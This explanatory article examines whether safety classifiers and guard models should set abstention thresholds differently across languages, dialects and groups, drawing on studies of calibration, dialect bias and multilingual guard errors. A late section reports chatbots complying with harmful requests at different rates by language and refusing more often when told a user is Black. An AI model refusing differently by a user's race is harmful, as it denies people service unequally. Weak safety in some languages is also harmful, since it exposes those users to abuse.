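# Should safety classifiers abstain differently across languages, dialects and subgroups?

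## What it means for a safety classifier to abstain

A safety classifier is a program that predicts whether a message is harmful. Social platforms run these classifiers on posts, and companies that offer AI chatbots use them to screen the underlying model's inputs and outputs. Classifiers used with chatbots are usually called guard models. When a classifier's confidence falls below a set level, it can abstain from deciding, and the system then defers the message to a person, a second model or a default action such as blocking. The rule for abstaining can be the same for everyone, or it can differ by language, dialect and social group.

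A classifier that uses one confidence threshold for every language can answer in some languages and abstain in others, even when it is right in all of them. Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage*, sent "hey siri what's the time" to OpenAI's model gpt-6-luna in English, Swahili and Javanese, among other languages, and asked it which of 59 intents the user had. The model picked the right intent in all three, but gave it a probability of 0.98 in English, 0.52 in Swahili and 0.30 in Javanese. An application that acts only on answers with a probability of at least 0.9 would handle the English request and leave the other two for a person. This task is intent detection, not safety, but a moderation system with one cut-off for every language follows the same rule. If the message were a harmless question about medicines, the English speaker might get an answer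 while the Swahili speaker waited for a reviewer or got a refusal.

### From a score to a decision

A classifier first turns the message into a score. *BanglaVeilGuard* (Hassan and Hossain, 2026) describes a guard for Bangla that uses simple features of the text, such as short sequences of characters and the proportion of Latin letters. A logistic model converts these features into probabilities for three labels: unsafe, safe, and safe but sensitive. Guard models that are language models, such as Llama Guard, write their verdict as text, and the score is the probability the model gives to "unsafe" as its first output token.

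OpenAI's moderation service returns a score between 0 and 1 for each category of harm. OpenAI tells developers to treat these scores as signals for their own policy, not as automatic blocking decisions. The simplest policy sets one threshold, say 0.5, and blocks everything above it. A policy that allows abstention needs two thresholds and treats the scores between them as uncertain.

Thimma Krishnaram, Hu and Saravanan (2026) built a hate-speech pipeline of this sort in *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions*. The pipeline allows posts scoring below 0.031, flags posts scoring above 0.80, and sends the rest to human review. They chose these thresholds on 738 English examples, to send as few posts as possible to review while allowing at most 5% of the hateful posts and flagging at most 10% of the harmless ones.

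They also tried a single confidence threshold, which is the more common design. Confidence is the probability of the more likely label, so posts with hate scores of 0.02 and 0.98 both have a confidence of 0.98. Their threshold of 0.965 allows posts that score up to 0.035, flags those that score 0.965 or more, and sends the rest to review. The review band now extends much higher. In English, the share of harmless posts that the pipeline flagged fell from 6.9% to 3.1%, and the share of all posts going to review rose from 13.8% to 19.7%.

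*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) defines a selective classifier as a pair (ŷ, ĉ), where ŷ(x) is the predicted label for a message x and ĉ(x) is the confidence in that label. The classifier returns ŷ(x) if ĉ(x) ≥ τ and abstains otherwise. The question of whether to treat languages and groups differently is then whether to use one τ for everyone or a separate τ for each group.

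A rule for abstaining can use more than the classifier's confidence. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two reasons to abstain. A message may be ambiguous, so that even a well-trained model cannot tell which label is right and more training data may not help. Or it may be novel, meaning too unlike the training data. Messages in a language that the developers hardly covered are likely to be novel. For these messages, confidence is an unreliable guide to when to abstain, because the classifier may be right with low confidence, as with the Javanese request, or wrong with high confidence.

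Abstention, which engineers first called the reject option, goes back to work by C. K. Chow in 1957. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) states Chow's rule, which rejects any input whose most probable label has a probability below a threshold. In *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), Chow derived the general relation between how often a recognition system rejects inputs and how often it errs.

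### Measuring a classifier that abstains

Suppose 1,000 messages arrive, 900 harmless and 100 harmful. The classifier decides 800 and defers 200, so its coverage, the share of messages it decides, is 80%. If 40 of those 800 decisions are wrong, its selective error, the error rate on the messages it decides, is 5%.

Suppose 28 of the 40 errors are false positives (harmless messages treated as harmful) and 12 are misses (harmful messages treated as harmless). The false positives are then about 3% of the harmless messages, and the misses are 12% of the harmful ones. Two languages can have the same selective error but very different mixes of false positives and misses, so that speakers of one lose more harmless posts while speakers of the other see more abuse.

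Error rates also need to be read together with the share of posts decided automatically. When Thimma Krishnaram and colleagues ran Tamil versions of their English test posts through the same pipeline, it sent 63.7% of the Tamil posts to review, against 13.8% of the English ones. Posts sent to review count neither as hateful posts allowed nor as harmless posts flagged. On those two error rates alone, the pipeline looks safer in Tamil, because it allowed 0.9% of hateful posts, against 4.0% in English, and flagged 6.0% of harmless posts, close to the 6.9% in English.

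Calibration is the agreement between a classifier's stated confidence and its actual accuracy. If a classifier is well calibrated, about 80 of every 100 decisions it makes with 80% confidence will be right. If only 60 are, it is overconfident. Liu and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested nine guard models on 12 benchmarks and found that they tended towards overconfidence, so a score of 0.9 from a guard model does not automatically mean a 90% chance of being right. Developers can improve calibration. In *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024), OpenAI announced scores that better matched the actual probability of a violation, but it warns in its current guide that policies built on the scores may need recalibration as the underlying model changes.

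Ranking quality is how well confidence places correct decisions above wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which equals the chance that a randomly chosen correct decision has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. If two correct decisions have confidences of 0.9 and 0.6, and two wrong ones have 0.7 and 0.5, there are four ways to pair a correct decision with a wrong one. The correct decision has the higher confidence in three of them, so the AUROC is 0.75. A random ranking would score 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking would score 1.

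A classifier can be well calibrated even if its confidence doesn't separate right decisions from wrong ones, and the reverse is also possible. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (Grimbly, 2026), a study of multiple-choice questions, gives the example of a model that is right 30% of the time and reports 30% confidence on every question. Its calibration is excellent, but its confidence is no help in choosing which questions to defer. Conversely, if a classifier reported a confidence of 0.60 for every correct decision and 0.55 for every wrong one, it would be poorly calibrated, yet a threshold of 0.58 would separate right from wrong perfectly.

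Outside English, the calibration of a model's confidence and its ability to rank right decisions above wrong ones can both get worse. Du and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, compared 25 models on tasks other than safety. On average, accuracy was 3.5 points lower than in English but confidence was only 1.8 points lower, and AUROC fell from 0.889 to 0.867. A separate threshold for a language can correct for confidence that is merely too low or too high, but if confidence ranks right and wrong decisions badly, no threshold will separate them well.

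### Where a deferred message goes

When a classifier abstains, the sender's message still needs a decision. It may go to human review, which requires reviewers who read the language, or to a second model. *PGuard* (2026) describes a cascade in which a fast guard scores all traffic and passes only flagged content to a second guard that reasons about it. That cascade passes on content because it is suspicious rather than because its classification is uncertain, but uncertain messages could take the same route.

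If no reviewer or second model deals with the message in time, the system takes its default action. Hassan and Hossain's guard blocks by default. It refuses a message when the probability of "unsafe" reaches 0.43, and it marks for "review" any other message whose top label has a probability of 0.55 or less. No person reads the messages marked for review. The system returns a fixed refusal or clarification without calling the chatbot.

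Other guards let the operator choose the default. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a guard with a middle class, "controversial", between safe and unsafe. The operator can have these messages counted as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode), which determines whether they are blocked or allowed by default. Chu, Wang and Huang (2026) remark in *TWGuard* that someone still has to make a policy decision when a guard has a middle class of this kind.

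The default action for deferred messages can matter more than the classifier's own errors. Suppose that 180 of the 200 deferred messages in the example above are harmless and 20 are harmful. If the system blocks them all, it blocks 208 of the 900 harmless messages, or 23% instead of 3%. If it allows them all, 32 of the 100 harmful messages get through instead of 12. Selective error stays at 5% either way because it excludes deferred messages. The band's width should therefore depend on how much harm false positives and misses do and how much effort a review takes.

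### Three kinds of group

"Group" can mean the language of the message, the dialect or identity of the speaker, or the people the message mentions.

A message's text usually shows what language it is in, and the main difficulty is that guard models are developed and tested unevenly across languages. According to Chu and colleagues, Llama Guard supports eight languages, and the training data of ShieldGemma, another guard model, are mainly English. Support for a language doesn't guarantee that a guard will read it correctly. The word 媳婦 (xífù) commonly means "daughter-in-law" in Taiwan and often "wife" in other Mandarin-speaking regions, so a guard that performs well on Mandarin overall may still misread messages from Taiwan. People also mix languages within a sentence. The hate-speech pipeline sent 29.7% of posts mixing Tamil and English to review, a rate between those for English and for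 Tamil.

Dialect and identity are attributes of the speaker, and the text may only hint at them. Jones and colleagues assume that the classifier has no group label when it decides, as when a face-recognition system is given a photograph but no record of gender. Applying a separate threshold to each group would require the operator to ask people which group they belong to or to infer it, and both raise legal questions.

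The group a message mentions is part of its content, whoever wrote it. Classifiers typically go wrong here by learning a shortcut, such as associating the name of a religion with abuse, and then misjudging comments where the association fails. Jones and colleagues studied this with CivilComments, a collection of 448,000 comments for training toxicity classifiers. They formed groups by combining the true label with whether the comment mentions Christianity, so non-toxic comments mentioning Christianity make up one group. Researchers can measure errors in that group afterwards, but a live system cannot give it a separate threshold. The system can only base a threshold on whether the comment mentions Christianity, because it does not yet have the true label.

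A message can belong to more than one kind of group. One harmless post in the hate-speech test said, in effect, that there is nothing bad about being a Muslim. The pipeline sent the English version to review and flagged the Tamil-English version outright. The English version presumably went to review because it mentioned a religion, and the change of language made the result worse.

### What equal treatment can mean

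An operator who wants to treat all languages the same has to decide whether to equalize the threshold, the abstention rate or the error rate. In an invented example, a classifier receives 1,000 messages in English and 1,000 in a less-tested language, and abstains when its confidence is below 0.90. It decides 800 of the English messages and gets 16 wrong, an error rate of 2%. In the other language it decides only 400 and also gets 16 wrong, which is 4%. Lowering that language's threshold to 0.70 would bring it up to 800 decided messages, but with 96 errors, or 12%. Raising the threshold to 0.95 would bring the error rate down to 2%, with 5 errors, but the classifier would decide only 250 messages.

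| What is equal | Threshold (English / other) | Automated share (English / other) | Selective error (English / other) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 0.90 / 0.90 | 80% / 40% | 2% / 4% |
| Automated share | 0.90 / 0.70 | 80% / 80% | 2% / 12% |
| Selective error | 0.90 / 0.95 | 80% / 25% | 2% / 2% |

Each row is a reasonable reading of "the same", and each leaves something unequal. This happens because the classifier can decide fewer messages with high confidence in the less-tested language, not because it is poorly calibrated. The figures are consistent with accurate confidence in both languages. For instance, the classifier is right on 80% of the 400 messages with confidence between 0.70 and 0.90. All three equalities hold together only if, at the shared threshold, both languages have the same proportion of messages above it and the same error rate among those messages.

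Measurements outside safety support this. Yao and colleagues found that, at a threshold of 0.9, gpt-6-luna automatically handled 59% of requests in English, 36% in Swahili and 27% in Javanese. They then gave each language its own threshold, aiming for a selective error of 5%. On each of the three systems they tested, the share of requests handled automatically was still 17 to 19 percentage points higher in English than the average for the other 50 languages. Grimbly tested models on multiple-choice questions in 16 African languages and found that they could answer only 7.6% of the questions without exceeding their English error rate.

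### Four policies

The simplest policy is to use the same threshold for everyone. It doesn't require knowing anyone's group, and it treats equal scores the same way. The hate-speech pipeline followed this policy, applying thresholds set on English data to Tamil without changing them.

A second policy sets a group threshold, which is a separate confidence threshold for each language, dialect or subgroup. It can equalise automated shares or selective error across groups, though seldom both, and it requires labelled examples from every group. One way to fit such thresholds is conformal prediction, a method that returns a set of possible labels with a guarantee on how often the set contains the true one. An older paper, *Multiple Reject Thresholds*, shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities are wrong, and proposes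 a threshold for each class. Those classes are labels rather than groups of people, but the same reasoning applies if the errors in the probabilities differ between languages.

The remaining two policies are for under-validated groups, which have too little labelled test data to establish the classifier's error rate. An operator can apply a stricter default to these groups. Either the classifier still decides, but only at higher confidence, or the system blocks deferred messages that it would allow from other groups. This guards against missing harmful messages, but it delays or blocks more harmless ones.

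Alternatively, the operator can defer every message from a group until someone has tested the classifier on that group. The outcome for each message then depends on what happens after deferral. A platform with no reviewers who read Javanese would end up blocking or allowing every Javanese message unread, which is also an automated decision.

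## How classifier errors differ by language and dialect

The right policy for a group depends on which mistakes the classifier makes on that group's messages when it never abstains. If it already flags too many harmless posts in a dialect, blocking uncertain posts by default hurts the dialect's speakers further. Allowing uncertain messages by default does more harm in languages where the classifier already misses abuse. Researchers have documented false positives mainly for dialects of English, and missed abuse mainly for languages with little training data.

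### African American English

Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, review two 2019 studies of dialect. One of them, *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, by Maarten Sap and four colleagues, examined widely used collections of posts that annotators had labelled for toxicity. Posts with features of African American English were more likely to carry a toxic label. Classifiers trained on these collections reproduced the pattern and were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English or if its author identified as African American. Sap and colleagues also told some annotators which dialect a tweet was probably in, and those annotators were significantly less likely to call it offensive, which suggests that part of the bias came from the labels.

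Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber trained a classifier on each of five annotated Twitter datasets and compared the classifiers' predictions on African American English and Standard American English. All five predicted abuse at substantially higher rates in African American English.

Tweets in the two dialects may differ in content, so a higher flag rate does not necessarily mean a higher false positive rate. HateCheck, a 2021 set of short test messages with known labels, allowed a more direct test of false positives. Some of its harmless messages contain slurs that the targeted community has reclaimed as terms of solidarity or affection. Four models, two of them commercial, correctly classified only about 18% to 40% of these messages, but almost all messages containing harmless swearing.

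Newer systems still classify reclaimed slurs poorly. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested eight systems on 300 posts, each containing one of three slurs. At least five annotators from the relevant community had judged whether each use was reclaimed or derogatory. The systems' Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, ranged from -0.10 to 0.30. For the n-word, almost every system scored below zero. WildGuard, a guard model from the research institute AllenAI, flagged every reclaimed post and nearly every derogatory one. OpenAI's moderation model gave raised hate scores to many reclaimed posts and scores near zero to many derogatory ones.

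Some of this disagreement is unavoidable because the annotators had to assume that the author belonged to the group, which a guard cannot determine from the post alone. The general-purpose models in the audit, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, are also old. *Multimodal large language models can make context-sensitive hate speech evaluations* tested models by giving them a hate-speech policy and simulated posts with details about the user. The larger models' judgements came close to those of 1,854 people, although demographic biases remained.

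Beyond slurs, the recent evidence on dialect is thinner. Ghimire (2025) found in *How AI Fails* that toxic-bert, an older open classifier, gave African American English an average toxicity score 1.8 times that of Standard American English. That ratio does not show how many posts cross a threshold. For example, average scores of 0.18 and 0.10 would produce the same ratio, though both are far below a cut-off of 0.5.

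Results can also depend on how researchers produce the dialect text. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training and are not safety classifiers. The researchers used fixed rules to convert 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer, into African American English. After the conversion, the models picked the better answer 4 percentage points less often, and all 17 scored the mainstream English versions higher on average. But on 2,365 pairs of texts written by people, only six of the 17 favoured the mainstream version. Speakers of the dialect had rated one set of the conversion rules 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning but only 3.01 for naturalness, so some of the penalty may have been for unnatural wording. The human-written pairs also had no prompts, which may have affected the scores.

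### What a single score per language hides

Many evaluations of guard models report one F1 score per language. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged messages that are harmful, with recall, the share of harmful messages that the guard flags. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) lists F1 scores for RTP-LX, a collection of toxic text in 28 languages. WildGuard scores 93.9 in English and 17.3 in Arabic, while PolyGuard, a guard trained on 17 languages, scores 91.2 and 84.9.

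WildGuard is evidently much worse in Arabic, but F1 doesn't show whether it misses more harmful messages or wrongly flags more harmless ones. A guard would score about 17 if it flagged only 9% of harmful messages and no harmless ones, or if it flagged every harmful message but nine in ten of its flags were wrong.

In *BABELSAFE*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) report the two errors separately for eleven guard models. They extracted safety rules from 17 regulatory sources and had language models write requests in 13 language settings, without translation. Some requests break a rule openly, while others hide the violation in the wording of a professional or official enquiry.

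| Guard model | Open requests: misses / false positives | Disguised requests: misses / false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 66% / 3% | 97% / 1% |
| Qwen3Guard (8B) | 56% / 6% | 96% / 0% |
| PolyGuard | 33% / 22% | 79% / 2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (20B) | 6% / 27% | 28% / 0% |

Most of these guards miss violations far more often than they wrongly flag acceptable requests, and they miss even more when the request is disguised. The comparison favours gpt-oss-safeguard, OpenAI's open guard, because it received the relevant rule with each request. The other three used their own policies, which may not cover, for example, a rule taken from Turkish guidance on AI.

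The error rates in the table are pooled over all the languages. Zhao and colleagues give results by language only for their own guard, BabelGuard-7B, and only as F1 scores. These barely vary, ranging from 0.95 to 0.99 on open requests and from 0.88 to 0.93 on disguised ones. But the guard's training data covered the same languages and rules as the test. The result shows that a guard can perform about equally well across 12 major languages (Canadian French is the thirteenth setting) when it has training data for all of them, but it is little evidence of how a guard would perform in a language without such data.

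Outside English, some classifiers miss more unsafe content, while others block harmless content more often. *SEALGuard* (2025) found that Llama Guard caught 58.8% of unsafe prompts in English and 49.6% in Southeast Asian languages. *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (2026) tested guards that check the actions of AI agents. It found that larger guards tended to block harmless steps more often outside English, while some smaller ones missed more attacks.

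Ordinary posts are a harder test for classifiers than most benchmarks. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026), trained native speakers labeled 540,000 tweets from a single day in 2022. Across eight languages, no classifier achieved both high precision and high recall at any threshold. Performance was particularly poor in non-European languages. It was also worse in English than in several other European languages, so plentiful training data did not guarantee the best result.

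### Five systems in eleven languages

Sabadin and colleagues compared both types of error language by language. They used test messages from HateCheck and its 2022 successor, Multilingual HateCheck, for which native-speaking experts wrote messages in ten more languages. They selected harmless messages that resemble hate speech, for instance because they quote an insult to condemn it, and hateful messages that express contempt for a group without slurs, swearing or explicit insults.

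They tested a keyword list, a multilingual toxicity classifier, two sizes of Qwen3Guard, and PolyGuard. For each system, they calculated the AUROC of its harm scores, not of its confidence. This AUROC is the chance that a random hateful message scores higher than a random harmless one. They compared it with the balanced accuracy of individual native-speaking annotators, which is the average of their accuracy on hateful messages and their accuracy on harmless ones.

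| Language | Qwen3Guard 8B: false positives / misses | PolyGuard: false positives / misses | AUROC: Qwen3Guard 8B / PolyGuard | Native speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26% / 9% | 61% / 1% | 0.84 / 0.87 | 0.99 |
| Mandarin | 23% / 24% | 61% / 6% | 0.80 / 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Polish | 31% / 19% | 64% / 3% | 0.77 / 0.79 | 0.95 |
| French | 30% / 12% | 63% / 5% | 0.80 / 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Arabic | 29% / 63% | 69% / 16% | 0.59 / 0.59 | 0.86 |
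| Hindi in Latin script | 20% / 77% | 57% / 40% | 0.54 / 0.54 | 0.92 |

In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system scored reliably lower than native-speaking annotators, by 6 to 55 points. Three of the four exceptions were in French, where the annotators' own score was low because they judged 55% of the messages officially labeled harmless to be hateful.

Using a larger model helped some languages much more than others. Averaged over nine of the eleven languages, AUROC rose from 0.65 with the small Qwen3Guard to 0.81 with the larger one. In Arabic it rose only from 0.55 to 0.59, and in romanised Hindi (Hindi in Latin letters, as many people write it online) it stayed at 0.54. PolyGuard did just as poorly in these two languages, although both are among its 17 training languages.

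Romanised Hindi also shows how an audit of false positives alone can mislead. All three guards flagged fewer harmless messages in Hindi than in any other language, but they also missed the most hate in Hindi. The keyword list flagged no harmless Hindi messages because its Hindi entries are in Devanagari, the usual script for Hindi, and matched nothing.

Sabadin and colleagues then tested whether languages with higher false-positive rates had lower miss rates. Across the languages, the correlation between the two rates was -0.91 for the keyword list and -0.73 for the toxicity classifier. A strong negative correlation suggests that some setting, such as where a language's scores lie relative to the threshold, determines which error its speakers get.

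The toxicity classifier's typical score for a harmless message was 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese, so a single threshold of 0.5 led to different error rates. In French, it flagged 42% of harmless messages and missed 54% of hateful ones. In Portuguese, it flagged 58% of harmless messages and missed 25% of hateful ones. Separate thresholds could make these error rates more alike, but the classifier would still be poor in both languages, because its AUROC was only 0.53 in French and 0.62 in Portuguese.

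The small Qwen3Guard showed no clear correlation between false-positive and miss rates across languages. PolyGuard showed a positive correlation when Hindi was excluded, and Arabic had the highest false-positive rate of any language and the highest miss rate apart from Hindi. Changing the threshold to reduce one of these errors would increase the other. The evidence that PolyGuard's miss rates differ between languages is stronger than the evidence that its false-positive rates do. The false-positive rates varied no more than chance would produce, after accounting for the many test messages that share a template.

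Developers built these guards to screen requests to chatbots, not to moderate hate speech, and the harmless messages in the tests are deliberately difficult, so the false-positive rates are weak evidence of how often the guards wrongly flag ordinary conversation. None of the eleven languages tested is among the world's worst-resourced, so the true gaps between languages may be larger.

The researchers also have a commercial interest. Sabadin founded and runs Tuteliq, which develops systems for detecting harmful behaviour online. Harding is its co-founder and chief scientific officer, and Kingston advises it. The company would benefit if buyers concluded that existing guards rely too much on wording. However, the study didn't test any Tuteliq products, and the study's code and the outputs for each message are public.

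### When English is the weaker language

Chatbots are sometimes less safe in English than in other languages. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, measured how often chatbots comply with harmful requests. They tested 61 configurations, each a model with particular sampling settings, on 315 requests in each of ten languages, and repeated each request ten times. In 22 configurations, the compliance rate was highest in English. Averaged over the Grok configurations, it was 22.0% in English and 12.3% in Bengali.

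The 22 configurations that did worst in English represent far fewer separate models, since they include all 16 Grok configurations, all four DeepSeek ones and two of the five Claude ones. GPT models often did worst in Swahili or Javanese. On a second set of prompts, again 22 of the 53 configurations did worst in English, but this group included eight GPT configurations and eight fewer from Grok. So an operator can't assume that a pattern found with one model or test will hold for another.

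This study measured chatbot refusals rather than classifier decisions, and it did not test how often the models refuse harmless requests in each language. A chatbot that refused every request in Bengali would therefore get a perfect score. Zhang and colleagues did find that few of Grok's safe answers came from failing to understand the request.

Refusals can also vary with dialect. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) found that two open-weight chatbots almost never refused instructions in African American English or Singlish, but refused more often when told that the user was Black. Dialect speakers may therefore get more answers from a chatbot but less protection, even if a toxicity classifier flags their posts too often.

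### When the labels are wrong

All these error rates depend on labels, which can be less reliable for some groups. Suppose annotators unfamiliar with a dialect mark 20 of 100 harmless posts as offensive, and a classifier trained on similar labels flags the same 20. An audit using the annotators' labels would find no errors, and a better classifier that allowed all 100 posts would appear to miss 20 offensive ones.

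Annotators' beliefs, as well as their knowledge, affect how they label text. In a 2022 study that Sabadin and colleagues cite, Sap and others found that annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. Labels from such annotators would hide a classifier's false positives on African American English and its failures to flag anti-Black language.

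Translation can also make labels wrong, because a translated message usually keeps the label of the English original even if its meaning changes. Zhang and colleagues asked native speakers to check 945 of the translated prompts they used, in Chinese, Thai and Bengali. The speakers rated 40 as poor or unintelligible and found notable problems in another 66. In one case, "hot-wire a car" had become "warm a car". A guard that correctly allowed that translation would be scored as having missed a harmful prompt.

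Even a correct translation can change how threatening a request sounds. Native speakers examined 30 well-translated prompts that models handled very differently from the English versions, and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12.

The rate at which translation changes a prompt's label is hard to measure. In *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026), a language model labeled English prompts and their translations separately. It gave the same label to both versions in 92.6% of pairs. Of the prompts it labeled harmful in English, it labeled 6.7% benign in translation. But its labels matched the original ones on only 88.7% of the English prompts, so some of the changes were probably model errors. Translation rarely seems to make text more toxic. *Omnilingual MT* (2026) used an automatic detector and reports added toxicity in under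 1.5% of translations across 207 languages. The greater risk is that translation makes harmful prompts milder, which makes a guard's miss rate look too high.

This matters because developers often test guards on translations. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes PolyGuardPrompts, a common test set with 17 languages, as a mix of natural conversations and human-checked machine translations.

Writing test messages directly in each language avoids translation errors but still requires reliable labels. Zhao and colleagues kept a message only if at least four of five language models agreed on its label. When people judged a sample in their own languages, they agreed with these labels 88% of the time for open requests but only 73% for chatbot responses. A measured difference of a few points between languages on chatbot responses could therefore come from the labels rather than the classifier.

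An automatic judge can also be less accurate in one language than in another. *Lost in Refusal* (2026) used a guard to count unsafe answers before and after fine-tuning chatbots on harmless data. For one chatbot, the share of Korean answers that the guard marked unsafe rose by 14.1 percentage points, while a native Korean reader who didn't know what the researchers expected found a rise of 6.0 points. On a small English sample, neither the guard nor human readers detected a change.

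Measuring classifier errors therefore requires native speakers who know the local context. AfriHate, a 2025 collection of datasets in 15 African languages, used annotators familiar with the regional culture. Classifier performance on it depended heavily on the language. The AfriHate paper also cites documented cases in the Global South where moderation was absent and others where keyword matching led to censorship.

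### What an audit should report for each group

An audit should give the false-positive rate and the miss rate for each language and dialect, at a stated threshold, with the number of messages and a confidence interval for each rate. Raw counts can mislead when a test set has far more safe messages than unsafe ones. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) tested its multilingual guard on 29,053 responses, of which only 16.6% were unsafe. The guard wrongly flagged about 6% of the safe responses and missed about 7% of the unsafe ones, but the paper concludes from the counts, 1,482 false positives and 360 misses, that the guard over-flags more than it misses.

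The audit should also report AUROC alongside native speakers' accuracy on the same messages, to show whether a different threshold could help. It should test messages that mix languages or use informal scripts, where people write that way, and state who wrote and labelled the messages.

Comparing error rates across groups requires comparable test messages. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026), the language model GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of harmless statements about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about other groups. When the researchers used the same sentences for every group, the excess for statements about Black people fell to 3.6 percentage points. Eight of the 13 false positives about Black people involved reclaimed slurs, which the original test included for only some groups.

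Small samples produce gaps between languages in measured error rates even when the true rates are equal. In simulations by Sabadin and colleagues, ten languages all had a true error rate of 10%, but the measured rates of the best and worst languages differed on average by 9.2 percentage points with 100 messages per language and by 4.6 points with 400. An audit should compare the gap it finds with the gap that chance alone would produce. Detecting one language with an error rate 10 points above the rest takes about 200 messages per language, and a 5-point difference takes about 800. These sample sizes apply separately to harmless and harmful messages.

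Finally, an audit should estimate how common harmful messages are in real traffic in each language. Tonneau and colleagues found that 0.29% of tweets were hateful. At that rate, a classifier with a 5% false-positive rate and a 10% miss rate would flag about 5,250 of every 100,000 tweets, and about 260 of those would be hateful.

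## How to test whether one confidence threshold serves every language

To find out whether one threshold serves every language, an operator can run labelled messages in each language through the classifier and record each answer with its confidence, since the error rate on all messages does not show which ones the classifier would defer. The operator can then measure the automated share and selective error at the threshold in use, plot how selective error changes as the threshold moves, and check calibration separately from ranking quality. The main evidence on how these measurements differ between languages comes from intent detection, multiple-choice questions and judging whether one sentence follows from another, rather than from content moderation.

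### Automated share and selective error at the threshold in use

An operator can measure the automated share without labels, and so can track it by language on live traffic. Measuring selective error requires labels, but leaving it out can hide a serious failure. When Yao and colleagues gave a small open model pairs of sentences to compare, it automated between 71% and 83% of the decisions in every language. Although these shares were fairly similar, the error rate among the automated decisions was 9% in English and up to 34% in other languages.

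Their main experiment tested three commercial interfaces, from OpenAI, Microsoft and Perplexity. Each interface takes a message and a multiple-choice question, and returns a probability for every option. The researchers drew 1,000 requests from MASSIVE, a public dataset of requests to a digital assistant, and sent each one in 51 languages. The question and its options, 59 possible intents, stayed in English, as when a developer writes one set of instructions for all users. The researchers fixed the sample, the threshold of 0.9 and the main comparison in writing before sending any requests.

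| | gpt-6-luna (OpenAI) | Microsoft-Decision-1 | Perplexity Decider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated share: English / Swahili / Javanese | 59% / 36% / 27% | 75% / 41% / 47% | 78% / 48% / 55% |
| Lowest automated share | 27% (Javanese) | 33% (Tamil) | 48% (Welsh) |
| Selective error in English | 5.1% | 3.6% | 3.6% |
| Highest selective error | 8.1% (Javanese) | 7.0% (Albanian) | 8.2% (Albanian) |

English had the highest automated share on all three interfaces. In 44 to 47 of the other 50 languages, depending on the interface, the share was lower than in English by more than chance would explain, even after correcting for multiple comparisons. Selective error stayed fairly low everywhere, so speakers of other languages mostly lost automation rather than accuracy.

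Much of what the interfaces deferred was right. The share of messages that a classifier gets right but defers is its accuracy minus the share it both automates and gets right:

right but deferred = accuracy − automated share × (1 − selective error)

For gpt-6-luna in Swahili, this is 66% − 36% × 0.942, or about 32% of all requests, compared with 22% in English. An operator can count these messages only in hindsight, because lowering the threshold to recover them would also let in some wrong answers.

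The gap depends on the threshold. In a smaller sample of 150 requests per language, gpt-6-luna's automated share in English was higher than the average for the other languages by 6 points at a threshold of 0.7, 12 points at 0.9 and 15 points at 0.95. An operator who raises the threshold for safety should therefore repeat the audit.

The audit should also use the exact instructions that the live system uses. Translating the question and the intent descriptions into each user's language widened the gap on gpt-6-luna but did not detectably change it on the other two interfaces. Hosted models can also vary from day to day. When the researchers sent gpt-6-luna the same requests on another day, about 6% of its decisions to automate or defer changed.

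### Comparing messages that are right in both languages

A lower automated share is partly justified if the classifier is less accurate in a language. To set aside the cases where deferring prevented an error, Yao and colleagues compared only requests that the interface classified correctly in both English and the other language. For a language L, let B be the set of those requests and n their number. Let H(L, u) be 1 if the interface automates request u in language L, and 0 if it defers it. The paired gap is then

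d(L) = (1/n) × Σ [H(English, u) − H(L, u)], summed over the requests u in B.

Suppose the classifier labels 600 requests correctly in both English and Swahili, and the interface automates 480 of them in English and 330 in Swahili. The paired gap is 150 out of 600, or 25 percentage points.

Averaged over the 50 languages, the gap was 11.2 points for gpt-6-luna, 11.7 for Microsoft's model and 8.6 for Perplexity's. All 150 gaps, one for each language on each interface, favoured English, but their size varied widely. On gpt-6-luna, Japanese trailed English by 2 points and Javanese by 37. Tamil trailed by 39 points on Microsoft's model but by 13 and 11 on the other two.

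A paired gap can appear even when the classifier is well calibrated. If it is right less often in Swahili, a well-calibrated classifier will be less confident there on average, including on some answers that are right. Yao and colleagues therefore recalculated the automated shares as if accuracy were 75% in every language. They kept each interface's rates of automating right and wrong answers, and changed only the mix of the two. The automated share for English was still 6.9 to 9.0 percentage points higher than for the average language.

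An older open classifier, fine-tuned on MASSIVE's training data in every language, had a much smaller paired gap of 1.8 points and automated 91% of English requests. But it also made more errors, and in Khmer, its worst language, 13.9% of its automated decisions were wrong.

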